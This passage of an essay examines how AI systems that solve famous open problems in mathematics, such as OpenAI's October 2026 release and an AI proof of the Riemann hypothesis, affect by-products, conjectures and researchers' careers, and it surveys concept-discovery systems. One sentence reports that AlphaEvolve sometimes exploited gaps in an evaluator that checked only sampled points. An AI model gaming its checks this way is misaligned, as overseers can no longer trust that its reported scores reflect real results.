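On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that attempts to prove the generalized hypothesis by a different argument and without AI. Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready, according to Mowshowitz. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours. McBurnett describes a public project in which about ninety people and their coding agents then formalised the draft in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also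 showed that the argument depends on a step that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

That step is now known to be true because the hypothesis is true, but using the AI proof to justify it would make Masullo's argument circular. The draft therefore does not provide a second proof, though it might still contain a useful reformulation. Persiflage doubts that the draft will succeed but says that Masullo would deserve praise for completing a different argument, or for ideas rich enough to lead to one. This is some evidence that a second proof could still earn credit.

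Before November, finding any self-adjoint operator with the right spectrum would have proved the hypothesis. Now that the numbers t are known to be real, one can construct such an operator by writing them along the diagonal of an infinite matrix, but this explains nothing. Mathematicians want an operator that they can define without knowing the zeros and that shows why the zeros resemble the eigenvalues of random matrices. That problem is as open as it was. The AI proof also does not supply the surface that the other programme needs to copy Weil's argument. Researchers in both programmes can no longer be the first to prove the hypothesis, but they still aim to explain it, and two weeks is too short a time to tell whether they will leave.

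### What a failed attempt led to

Claude had already tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. According to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*, published on 1 October, the attempt still led to a large advance on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the advance using a different, more intuitive approach, and also found new information about how the primes are distributed.

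Lamzouri compares the episode to an archaeological site, where big machines extract the treasure quickly and people dig carefully to understand how it came to be buried there. In this case, Claude's result prompted the careful work instead of stopping it. The advance was a by-product of a search for something else. Lamzouri's approach was a second route to a result that Claude had already reached, and according to the fourth premise, work of this kind will become rarer.

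Circumstances favoured the partial result. The hypothesis was still open, someone who cared about the result had the relevant expertise, and the failed attempt remained available. If Claude had succeeded in the summer, mathematicians might have paid much less attention to the partial result.

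## Statistics: what AI results contain and where researchers' attention goes

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 provides a much larger sample than a single episode like Lamzouri's for judging how often a machine's search leaves something that people can build on. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, one group for each result, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

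### The release of 6 October

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give a breakdown of the 372 results in percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers of problems:

| | Problems | Share of the 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Fully solved | 234 | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases only | 100 | 2.5% |
| Result is a counterexample | 78 | 2.0% |
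| Complete proof in Lean | 156 | 3.9% |

The last two rows overlap with the ones above them. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. At that price, OpenAI could look for a second proof of each of the 372 results for $37,000 to $372,000 in total, although a few of the hardest would cost far more. If the company doesn't pursue other ways to prove these results, cost is unlikely to be the reason.

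More than 3,600 of the problems produced no published result, though each attempt may have left a partial result like the one Lamzouri took up. Any such results are harder to recover than the published ones, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten problems, all of them successes.

### What is new in the proofs

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 372 results introduce a new definition, method or conjecture, but Leech and colleagues comment on how original the leading results are and whether they have led to further work. Two of these results show how much a count of solutions leaves out.

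The first concerns Hilbert's tenth problem. Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and since 1970 mathematicians have known that none exists. The same question about fractions stayed open. The obvious plan was to find an equation that describes the whole numbers among the fractions. Other sets can be described this way. For example, a fraction x is zero or positive exactly when x = a² + b² + c² + d² has a solution in fractions. If some equation picked out the whole numbers, adding it to any problem about whole numbers would turn that problem into one about fractions. A procedure for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible.

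Nobody had found such an equation, and the model's 62-page proof doesn't use one. It relies on two other new number theory results from the same release. This fits the argument for foreclosure, because the obvious plan would have produced a tool for turning questions about whole numbers into questions about fractions, and the model's route did not. But that tool may not exist. A 1992 conjecture by Barry Mazur implies that no equation of this kind can pick out the whole numbers. If Mazur was right, the obvious plan could not have worked, and nothing was lost by avoiding it.

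The second result, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote a reader who saw "nothing much" original in the proof. The paper contains a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of various primes, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the release cite it, and mathematicians outside OpenAI have already followed it up. Its result about zeros was superseded within seven weeks, when Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, so any lasting value it has must come from its by-products.

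Roman Sauer gives a third example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short statements that mathematicians sent in within days of the release. Sauer's favourite trick replaces a smooth space with a measurable object made of layers. The trick and two papers that use it turned up in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model found uses that Sauer had not seen for a by-product of earlier human work. Specialists are badly placed to make this kind of discovery, which also depends on someone continuing to invent such tricks.

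In July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* said, roughly, that the best AI results up to then had applied known techniques and that building new theory would be a further step. The October release is much larger, but the examples that Leech and colleagues and Sauer describe mostly apply known techniques too.

A result can also matter only for its idea. One of the 372 papers gives a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform. It takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps for n data points, compared with about n log n for the standard fast method. For a billion data points, ignoring constant factors, this saves about a hundredth of one step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do "all sorts of new things" with them. If he is right, most of the by-products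 are still to come, and they depend on somebody reading the papers.

A small study could replace these impressions with an estimate. Specialists could read 50 results chosen at random and record which introduce a concept or method useful elsewhere. If they found five, the share among all 372 would probably lie between 3% and 22%. To interpret that figure, they would have to grade 50 human papers on comparable problems by the same standard, without knowing which papers came from the model. They would also have to repeat the grading some years later, because in 1976 few readers could have said what the regularity lemma would be good for.

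Conjectures would be the easiest item to count, since authors usually label them. Nicholas Williams remarks in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures should be, as well as solve open problems. OpenAI asked its model for solutions, so few new conjectures alongside them would be unsurprising. The release can't show whether the model could have supplied good ones.

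### One third of the famous problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that people and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

djbinder ranks problems by how often papers mention them. This has the advantage that nobody's opinion enters into the ranking, and papers often mention a problem because their own results depend on it, so the ranking partly reflects usefulness. But it also favours old problems with memorable names. A question that three specialists consider the key to their field, and that has no name, would hardly register.

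ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead uses language models to compare problems two at a time and judge which is more important, taking into account fame, reach across fields and what a solution would mean. A statistical model then turns these judgements into a ranking. Leech and colleagues found 90 of the top 500 in OpenAI's release alone. By both rankings, AI systems have been solving problems people care about, which answers the suspicion that companies solve only obscure ones. Neither ranking is designed to predict which problems would generate new theory.

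djbinder also tested the idea that AI systems are mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The difference is too small to mean much. If, for illustration, the AI share came from 60 results, chance alone could produce anything from about 11% to 32%.

The share in OpenAI's release is almost the same, at 21%, but the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) got a lower figure in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题*. It searched the summaries for words such as "disproof" and "counterexample" and found about 50 results, or 13%. A keyword search probably misses some. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, mentions a result constructing a hyperbolic group that is not residually finite, and a summary could describe such a group without using the word "counterexample".

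These figures are evidence against one explanation of why AI results might have few by-products, which is that most of them are isolated counterexamples. But we can infer little from them about the by-products themselves, because the unit distance disproof brought a technique into a new subject even though it was a counterexample, and a proof of a true statement can lead to as little further mathematics as the chessboard enumeration did.

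### Lists, dates and denominators

Any count of solved problems also reflects errors in the list it uses. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's online list of Erdős problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone noticed the existing solutions. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but counting them as new would overstate the number of discoveries in that period. The magazine also describes a case more relevant to by-products, in which techniques related to an AI result were used to solve other problems within days.

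Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely say how many problems they tried. For their own test, Bloom chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems in advance, based on their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems had to settle them in Lean without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. With so few successes, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on problems of this kind could be from under 1% to about 10%.

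This figure is not directly comparable to the 32 famous problems, though it looks much worse, because the budget was small, the answer had to be a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI's strongest model was not used. This time OpenAI has also disclosed how many problems it attempted, and it fully solved only 5.9% of them.

Researchers could also use this list to study by-products. They could record when and how each of the 68 problems is settled, and count the later papers that use part of the solution, beyond the result itself, for another purpose. In ten years they could compare the problems that machines settled with those that people settled, though imperfectly, since machines and people would not settle the same kinds of problem.

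So far, there are only cruder signs. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, the main server for preprints, doubled in some areas in less than a year, but adds that the extra contributions are hard to value. The increase could mean that researchers are exploring more neglected routes, or that many papers are following the same easy one.

### Whether good problems run out

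A month before OpenAI's release, Tao (2026) also worried on the social network Mathstodon that good open problems could become scarce because they are now being used up without being renewed. He compared this to a country running short of drinking water beside an ocean. There are infinitely many possible problems, such as finding the digit of π at some extremely distant position, but almost all of them are too easy or too hard to teach anybody anything, and they connect to nothing else.

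A simple calculation shows why this matters even if AI speeds up discovery at first. Suppose a list contains 100 good problems and people solve 0.9 of them a year, based on the rate of a little under one a year for djbinder's list before 2026. Suppose also that half of human solutions have an important by-product, but only one in 20 AI solutions does. (These last two figures are invented and unfavourable to AI.) AI systems that settle 64 problems a year will finish the list within two years and produce five by-products. People working without AI would produce about one by-product in that time, but they would catch up after about 11 years and have about 45 after a century.

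So the same assumptions could put AI ahead in a forecast to 2030 and far behind in one to 2060. The long-run loss disappears if people digest the AI proofs and find the missing by-products there, or if new problems replace the old ones quickly enough. Tao doubts that they will. People who solved a problem have usually thought of new ones as a result, but reading a machine's solution may not have the same effect.

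Wilton makes a similar point about mathematicians rather than mathematics. He calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. One can accept this without believing that any theorem will go undiscovered. But if people choose what to learn partly by looking at open problems, as Alpöge did, losing the problems also changes what they know.

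### Forty-one million papers

The largest statistical study of AI and the range of research, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI methods and checked its results against experts' judgements. The model's score of 0.875 combines the share of flagged papers that really use AI with the share of AI papers that it flagged. It would get the same score if both shares were 87.5%.

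Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics was 4.63% smaller, and follow-on engagement was 22% lower.

To measure range, Hao and colleagues had a language model turn each paper into a point in a space with many dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers spread out. Follow-on engagement measures how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite one another. Researchers still build on AI papers, but the papers that do so cite one another less often. For example, ten papers that cite the same earlier paper form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs when the earlier paper did not use AI, a drop of 22% means that this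 happens in about seven pairs when it did.

The second finding is closer than the first to the fourth premise. The proofs of Szemerédi's theorem were fruitful largely because each group borrowed from the others, and there would be less borrowing in a field where everybody responds separately to the same machine result. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards data-rich areas, where it automates established work.

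These figures do not establish that discoveries were lost. Scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, and energetic scientists in busy fields may have adopted it first. Papers that appear within weeks of each other can hardly cite each other, so faster research could lower follow-on engagement without any loss of interest. Comparing two groups of papers also does not show what happened to science as a whole, because AI papers can cover a narrower range than other papers and still widen the total range by adding topics that nobody had studied before.

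The study also does not cover mathematics. Its six disciplines are biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. For most of the period, "AI" meant software that finds patterns in data, which has little in common with a system that writes proofs. The nearest mathematical equivalent of a data-rich area may be one with many clearly stated conjectures and a large formal library. If AI systems drew mathematicians towards such areas, subjects whose basic definitions are not yet settled would get less attention.

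OpenAI's release shows no obvious crowding of this kind. The results cover 17 areas, and 机器之心 counts 31 results in number theory, or 8% of the total. Number theory and arithmetic geometry make up 23% of the open problems on ProofAtlas's list. But the boundaries between areas may differ in the two classifications, and the comparison would mean more with a breakdown of the 4,000 attempted problems by area.

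### Who will be there to look

Exploring a second route requires a trained mathematician, and most of the people who could do it in 2040 are now students or have yet to start. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, so the figure includes little if any reaction to OpenAI's release or to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

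For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about five and a half percentage points. The larger uncertainty is about who replied, since worried people have more reason to fill in a survey about AI. The question also covers only the direction of change, so the answers are compatible with either a minor delay to discoveries or a serious one. Suppose everybody started with a 50% chance of staying in mathematics. If that chance fell to 40% for the 70% who reported a drop, mathematics would keep 14% fewer of these people. If it fell to 10%, mathematics would keep 56% fewer. Assuming that the chance of a discovery is proportional to the number of people looking, the yearly chance of 10% in the earlier invented example would fall to 8.6% or 4.4%, respectively.

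People are also poor at predicting their own careers, and someone who is frightened in September may not resign in June. Repeating the survey and then counting who left would be much more useful than the first round. The count should include what the remaining people work on, because a mathematician who stays but changes subject is also a loss to the old one.

The statements in *Proofs and Prompts* are testimony from people who chose to write within days of a shock, and the editors describe them as gut feelings. They are useful mainly for suggesting mechanisms. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have enough incentive to spend the years it takes to become good at mathematics. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, written against a Caltech event where participants were to work on research problems by prompting language models, says that AI announcements harm the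 careers of people who are partway through proving the same results. The letter also argues that mathematicians keep a field healthy after a result by explaining their methods, training students and taking care not to overtake a colleague at the last moment, and that AI companies do none of this. OpenAI has since promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes about major AI results, which would address at least the lack of explanation.

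Xiaolei Wu's statement is the most specific. Wu read the group theory section of OpenAI's list and saw "almost all the major open problems in my field", including the Boone–Higman conjecture. This conjecture says, roughly, that if a procedure can decide when two combinations of a group's basic operations are equal, the group fits inside a simple group with a finite description. The Whitehead conjecture was still open. Apart from a few such open problems, Wu's field is in the same situation as foliations was when researchers left it in the 1970s.

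Group theory could therefore provide the test that the foliations story lacks, because this time researchers can collect the figures as they appear. Each year they could count the new doctoral students, preprints and second proofs in the parts of group theory whose main problems have been solved, and compare them with the counts in parts where few have been solved. Mathematicians took a couple of years to leave Thurston's field, so the first useful numbers should be available around the end of 2028.

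## AI systems that look for concepts and conjectures of their own

Collecting such figures for group theory will take years, but existing AI systems already allow a different comparison. Some of them search for conjectures, concepts or better examples instead of a proof of one given statement. These systems should also narrow mathematics if AI itself causes the narrowing, but they should produce results that people can build on if the cause is the fixed target.

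### Early programs and why they slowed down

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that started with elementary concepts such as sets and looked for new ones. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, determined what it examined next. One of them was to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that other heuristics rated each discovery for usefulness and "interestingness", and that AM then added the discoveries to its vocabulary of concepts.

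AM's progress didn't last, and Haase (1987) remarked in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Lenat and Brown say AM stalled because it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the fields it reached. AM stored concepts as short LISP programs, and LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often gave another useful one, but small changes to a heuristic almost always gave a useless one.

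Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, worked in several fields, including number theory and graph theory. It combined known concepts using a fixed set of production rules. Its measures of interest favoured, among other things, simple definitions that sort examples in an unusual way. One of its inventions was the refactorable number, a number divisible by its own count of divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 divides 9. Two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990, so this was also an independent rediscovery. But HR could form only the concepts its production rules could build, and neither program could do much to improve the rules people had given it.

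### Conjectures from a table of graphs

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, looked mainly for inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. Far too many inequalities hold for every graph on a finite list, and most are of no interest. *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) describes a successor that handles this problem with a table of a few hundred graphs and their properties.

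The extract below from such a table covers four regular graphs, meaning graphs in which every point has the same number of links. A graph's independence number is the size of the largest set of points, no two of which are joined. Its matching number is the size of the largest set of links, no two of which share an endpoint.

| Graph | Matching number | Independence number |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 |
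| Square | 2 | 2 |
| Four points, all joined | 2 | 1 |
| Two groups of four, every point joined to the whole other group | 4 | 4 |

TxGraffiti considers every straight line that lies on or above all the data points and picks the one with the smallest total gap. Here the result is

independence number ≤ matching number,

which is exact for three of the four graphs. The program ranks inequalities by how many graphs make them exact. It then drops most of those that are never exact for a graph the earlier ones have missed. The condition that the graph is regular matters, because three points in a row have independence number 2 but matching number 1.

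Mathematicians have since proved this inequality for all regular graphs with at least one link. In a short proof, let S be a largest set of unjoined points in a graph where every point has r links. Any k points of S have kr links, all leading outside S, and no outside point can receive more than r of them, so the k points have at least k neighbours. By a theorem of Philip Hall, each point of S can then be paired with a different neighbour, which gives as many separate links as S has points. The inequality is useful because the matching number is easy to compute and the independence number is generally very hard to compute. Mathematicians have also extended it to all connected graphs with at least two points, by multiplying the independence number by the smallest number of links at any point and the matching number by the largest.

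Davila describes six of the program's conjectures that people later proved, and Caro, Davila and colleagues (2021) proved and generalised several in *Conjectures of TxGraffiti*. Some of these conjectures concern zero forcing, a process that starts with a few blue points in a graph. Whenever a blue point has exactly one neighbour that isn't blue, that neighbour turns blue. The zero forcing number is the smallest number of starting points that turns the whole graph blue. *Another conjecture of TxGraffiti concerning zero forcing and domination in graphs* (2024) reports that proving one conjecture about this number led to a larger body of work, and that many others remain open. *Zero Forcing and Vertex Independence Number on Cubic and Subcubic Graphs* (2024) studies one of the open conjectures.

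TxGraffiti proposes conjectures and leaves the proofs to people, so it doesn't rule out any approach to proving them. But it relates only quantities that somebody has already defined, and many of its conjectures turn out to be false as soon as someone tests them on more graphs.

Machine learning has also helped people define a new quantity. In a 2021 DeepMind study that Davila summarises, a neural network learned to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements. The researchers identified the measurements that mattered most to the predictions, combined them into a quantity they named the natural slope, and proved a theorem relating it to the signature.

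### Euler's formula from a collection of surfaces

The Euler characteristic, which Thurston's theorem on foliations uses, is V − E + F for a surface with V corners, E edges and F faces. For a cube it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1758 Euler conjectured that every polyhedron gives 2, but a picture frame, which has a hole through it, gives 0. Mathematicians eventually explained the exceptions with homology, which counts a shape's separate pieces (b₀), its independent loops (b₁) and, for ordinary closed surfaces, the cavities it encloses (b₂). *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could arrive at these numbers and connect them with Euler's formula.

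They divided each surface into triangles and described it by two tables of numbers. One records which corners each edge joins, and the other which edges surround each triangle. Linear algebra gives each table a rank, the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others. If the ranks are r₁ and r₂, then

b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂, b₂ = F − r₂.

A tetrahedron has V = 4, E = 6 and F = 4, and both ranks are 3, so b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1. The ranks always cancel in b₀ − b₁ + b₂, which leaves V − E + F. The system received the ranks and the sizes of the tables, but none of these formulas.

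The system consists of two agents trained by reinforcement learning and a theorem prover. The conjecturing agent steers an algorithm that assembles formulas to fit the examples, and the sceptical agent adjusts the weight of each example. When the prover proves a nondegenerate statement, the round ends, the conjecturing agent receives its largest reward, and the sceptical agent receives an equally large penalty. The conjecturing agent also receives a small extra reward for longer statements. Neither agent receives a reward for using homology.

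In the simplest test, with spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces, the full system connected b₁ = 0 with V − E + F = 2. It also succeeded in a harder test that included disconnected surfaces. Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system and repeated the simplest test:

| Version | Statements using V − E + F | Statements using b₁ | Proved statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
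| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Formula-fitting only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding proofs made almost no difference to how often the system used V − E + F but raised its use of b₁ by about three quarters. A likely reason is that V − E + F = 2 is visible in the data on spheres but false for doughnuts. A proof therefore needs a condition that excludes doughnuts, such as b₁ = 0. This is the best evidence in these experiments that rewarding proofs need not narrow a search. The system could change its statement when a proof failed, which a system that has to settle a given conjecture cannot do.

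But Aggarwal and colleagues concede that describing surfaces by such tables was itself a historic breakthrough, and the system was given that description. They also knew what to look for. More than 90% of the full system's statements did not use b₁, and some of its output was trivial or false, so a concept that nobody had seen before could easily go unnoticed among them.

They also gave the simplest data to five language models and asked for an interesting formula. With six mild prompts, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 attempts, and the other four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, never did. After a strong hint about shape, Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one. All the models had been trained on text about homology, so this tests recognition rather than invention. Astra usually responded to the hint with a formula that held for every surface in the data but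 was not connected to shape. These answers counted as failures only because the graders wanted a particular human concept.

### Sixty-seven problems with a score

AlphaEvolve does have targets, but they are scores to improve, and most are not statements to prove or disprove. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 problems, most of which ask for an object that is as large, small or dense as possible. The system keeps a population of programs, somewhat like the archive in MAP-Elites. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator runs and scores the results. In one mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. In another, a program has to produce a good object for every size of the problem.

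AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. One improvement concerns Kakeya sets in three dimensions over a field with p elements, where p is a prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The new sets have

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points, while the best general lower bound shows that at least 39 are necessary. The two largest terms were already known, so the gain is small. Google's Deep Think then found a proof that the construction works, and AlphaProof turned it into Lean.

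The related problem of Nikodym sets was more fruitful. A Nikodym set contains, for every point of the space, a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were difficult to analyse with Deep Think. The researchers replaced them by hand with simpler surfaces and a random element, which gave a better construction than any previously known. Tao wrote this up in a separate paper, and AlphaEvolve's output on the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture inspired a second. At least two of the 67 problems led to further research within the project, even though the system was only optimising a score.

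People still chose the problems and how to score them. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, notes that these problems suit optimisation. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice almost always led to much better results. They consider the system good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

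### Mathematics as a network of proofs

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) propose a more general way to think about discovery. They picture every provable statement as a point and every proof step as a link from the statements it uses to the one it produces. The network is a hypergraph because a step can use several statements.

Most of this network is worthless. Joining ten true statements in pairs with "and", then repeating the process with the results, produces about a hundred million true but uninteresting statements after three rounds. Abstraction makes human mathematics manageable by packing a large part of the network into a single point, such as a definition or a lemma. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a finding that writing out the longest proof in Mathlib using only Lean's basic terms expands it from about 600 lines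 to about 10¹⁰⁴.

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics on its own. It should work in a language that can express new concepts, produce proofs that others can check, and recognise whether a theorem is new. It should propose theorems and prove them, propose definitions, select a few results as its discoveries, give reasons for the selection, and develop a research programme. Independent tests should confirm its choices. When the system adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, it should keep finding new things without limit. As far as they know, no system has yet met this last criterion, the one AM failed.

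The criteria leave a lot to judgement. Barkeshli and colleagues asked three language models to rate five existing systems, and the models gave three different answers on whether AlphaEvolve proposes new definitions (no, yes and partly).

One of the measures they discuss gives the value of an abstraction as

cost of the existing proofs − cost of the abstraction − cost of the proofs rewritten to use it.

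Suppose that ten proofs contain the same 20-step argument, for a total of 200 steps. Stating the argument once as a lemma takes 20 steps and using it ten times takes another ten, so the lemma saves 170 steps. If only one proof contains the argument, the lemma adds a step. A good concept therefore scores well on this measure only after people or machines have used it several times. A by-product of an abandoned approach has usually not been used enough to score well.

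### When interest becomes the target

Any measure of interest is also a target, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest rating a theorem by its efficiency, defined as the length of its simplest proof divided by the length of its statement. Fermat's last theorem would score highly, but so would a statement about an extremely distant digit of π, because the statement is short and the only known proofs are enormous calculations. Tao uses such a statement as an example of a problem that teaches nobody anything. Even much simpler scores can be exploited. For example, when an evaluator for AlphaEvolve checked only a sample of points for a condition that should hold everywhere, the system sometimes exploited the gaps.

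A different weakness of a measure based on human judgement is that it may only repeat existing taste. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a system named Fermat that develops its own measure of what is interesting by evolutionary search, but earns its reward for reproducing a given set of goals. If those goals are familiar theorems, the measure will favour whatever leads to them.

If searching for one proof prevents other discoveries, they are ones people would otherwise have made, so an AI system with human taste is well suited to recovering them. It would be more likely to miss concepts that look unpromising at first, as Kazhdan's Property (T) did.

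Aggarwal and colleagues reply that nobody may need to score interest directly. Their agents used homology because it helped them produce provable statements. But people still chose the data, the vocabulary and the checks that exclude trivial statements, and these choices may partly select for interest, as a score would.

Another solution is to keep a target but make it very broad. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest giving a system an endless supply of randomly chosen polynomial equations, and rewarding it for finding the whole-number solutions or proving that this is intrinsically hard. This favours general methods, which are rewarded for every equation they settle, over calculations that settle only one. Similarly, a system rewarded for chessboards of every size would have an incentive to find the colouring proof, because enumeration soon becomes too slow. I find this the most convincing of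 the replies, although it is only a proposal and the choice of problems would still reflect somebody's taste.

### Cost and yield

The published figures allow only a rough comparison with OpenAI's October release, for which the cost is the estimate by Leech and colleagues.

| System | Searches for | Reported cost | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased model | Solutions to about 4,000 set problems | About $100 to $1,000 per result | 372 results |
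| AlphaEvolve | Better objects in 67 problems | Up to a few hours of preparation per problem, and a few dollars for language models on one simple problem | Several improvements and two further papers |
| TxGraffiti | Inequalities between known quantities | 30 to 60 minutes to compute the table, then minutes per query | At least six conjectures that people later proved |
| The polyhedra system | Provable statements of its own | Training on an ordinary laptop | One known concept recovered |

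OpenAI's model settled by far the most open problems. The other systems are cheap to run, but the table leaves out their largest expense, the labor of the people who choose the data, sort through the output and prove the conjectures. The systems also produce different kinds of results, and a concept like homology can be more valuable than hundreds of inequalities. To separate the effect of the target from that of the system, researchers would have to run the same system on both kinds of target with equal computing power. Hadari and Koberda's proposed experiment with finite graphs would come close to this.

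### Several proofs and records of failure

A company can explore more widely while still pursuing famous conjectures, most simply by asking for several proofs of each theorem. Gauss found several proofs of quadratic reciprocity, and they gave him the tools for the higher reciprocity laws. When Petrov and colleagues asked language models for several methods at once, the models produced more methods but were somewhat less accurate. That test used problems with known solutions, and it doesn't show whether anyone would build on the extra proofs.

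Repeating the search could be expensive. If 4% of a model's correct proofs use a rare method, it takes an average of 25 correct proofs to get one that uses it. At $100 to $1,000 per proof, this would cost $2,500 to $25,000, and four times as much if the share is 1%. Telling the model to avoid its first method would probably be cheaper, as long as someone checks that the second proof isn't the same argument in different terms.

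Using a mix of language models may help too. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse when it used only expensive models than when it occasionally used cheaper ones as well. They suggest that the weaker models added variety, even though their ideas were generally worse.

Some systems already make use of failed attempts. When someone refutes one of TxGraffiti's conjectures, the counterexample can be added to its table to improve the next round of conjectures. Minimo, a system that invents and proves its own theorems, treats a failed proof as a successful proof of whatever intermediate results it reached, and learns from those. Lamzouri's work on Claude's partial result shows that people can also benefit from incomplete attempts. But there seems to be no controlled test of how much records of failed attempts help. One could use Aggarwal and colleagues' method to run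 the same system with and without its record of failures and compare the concepts each version produces.
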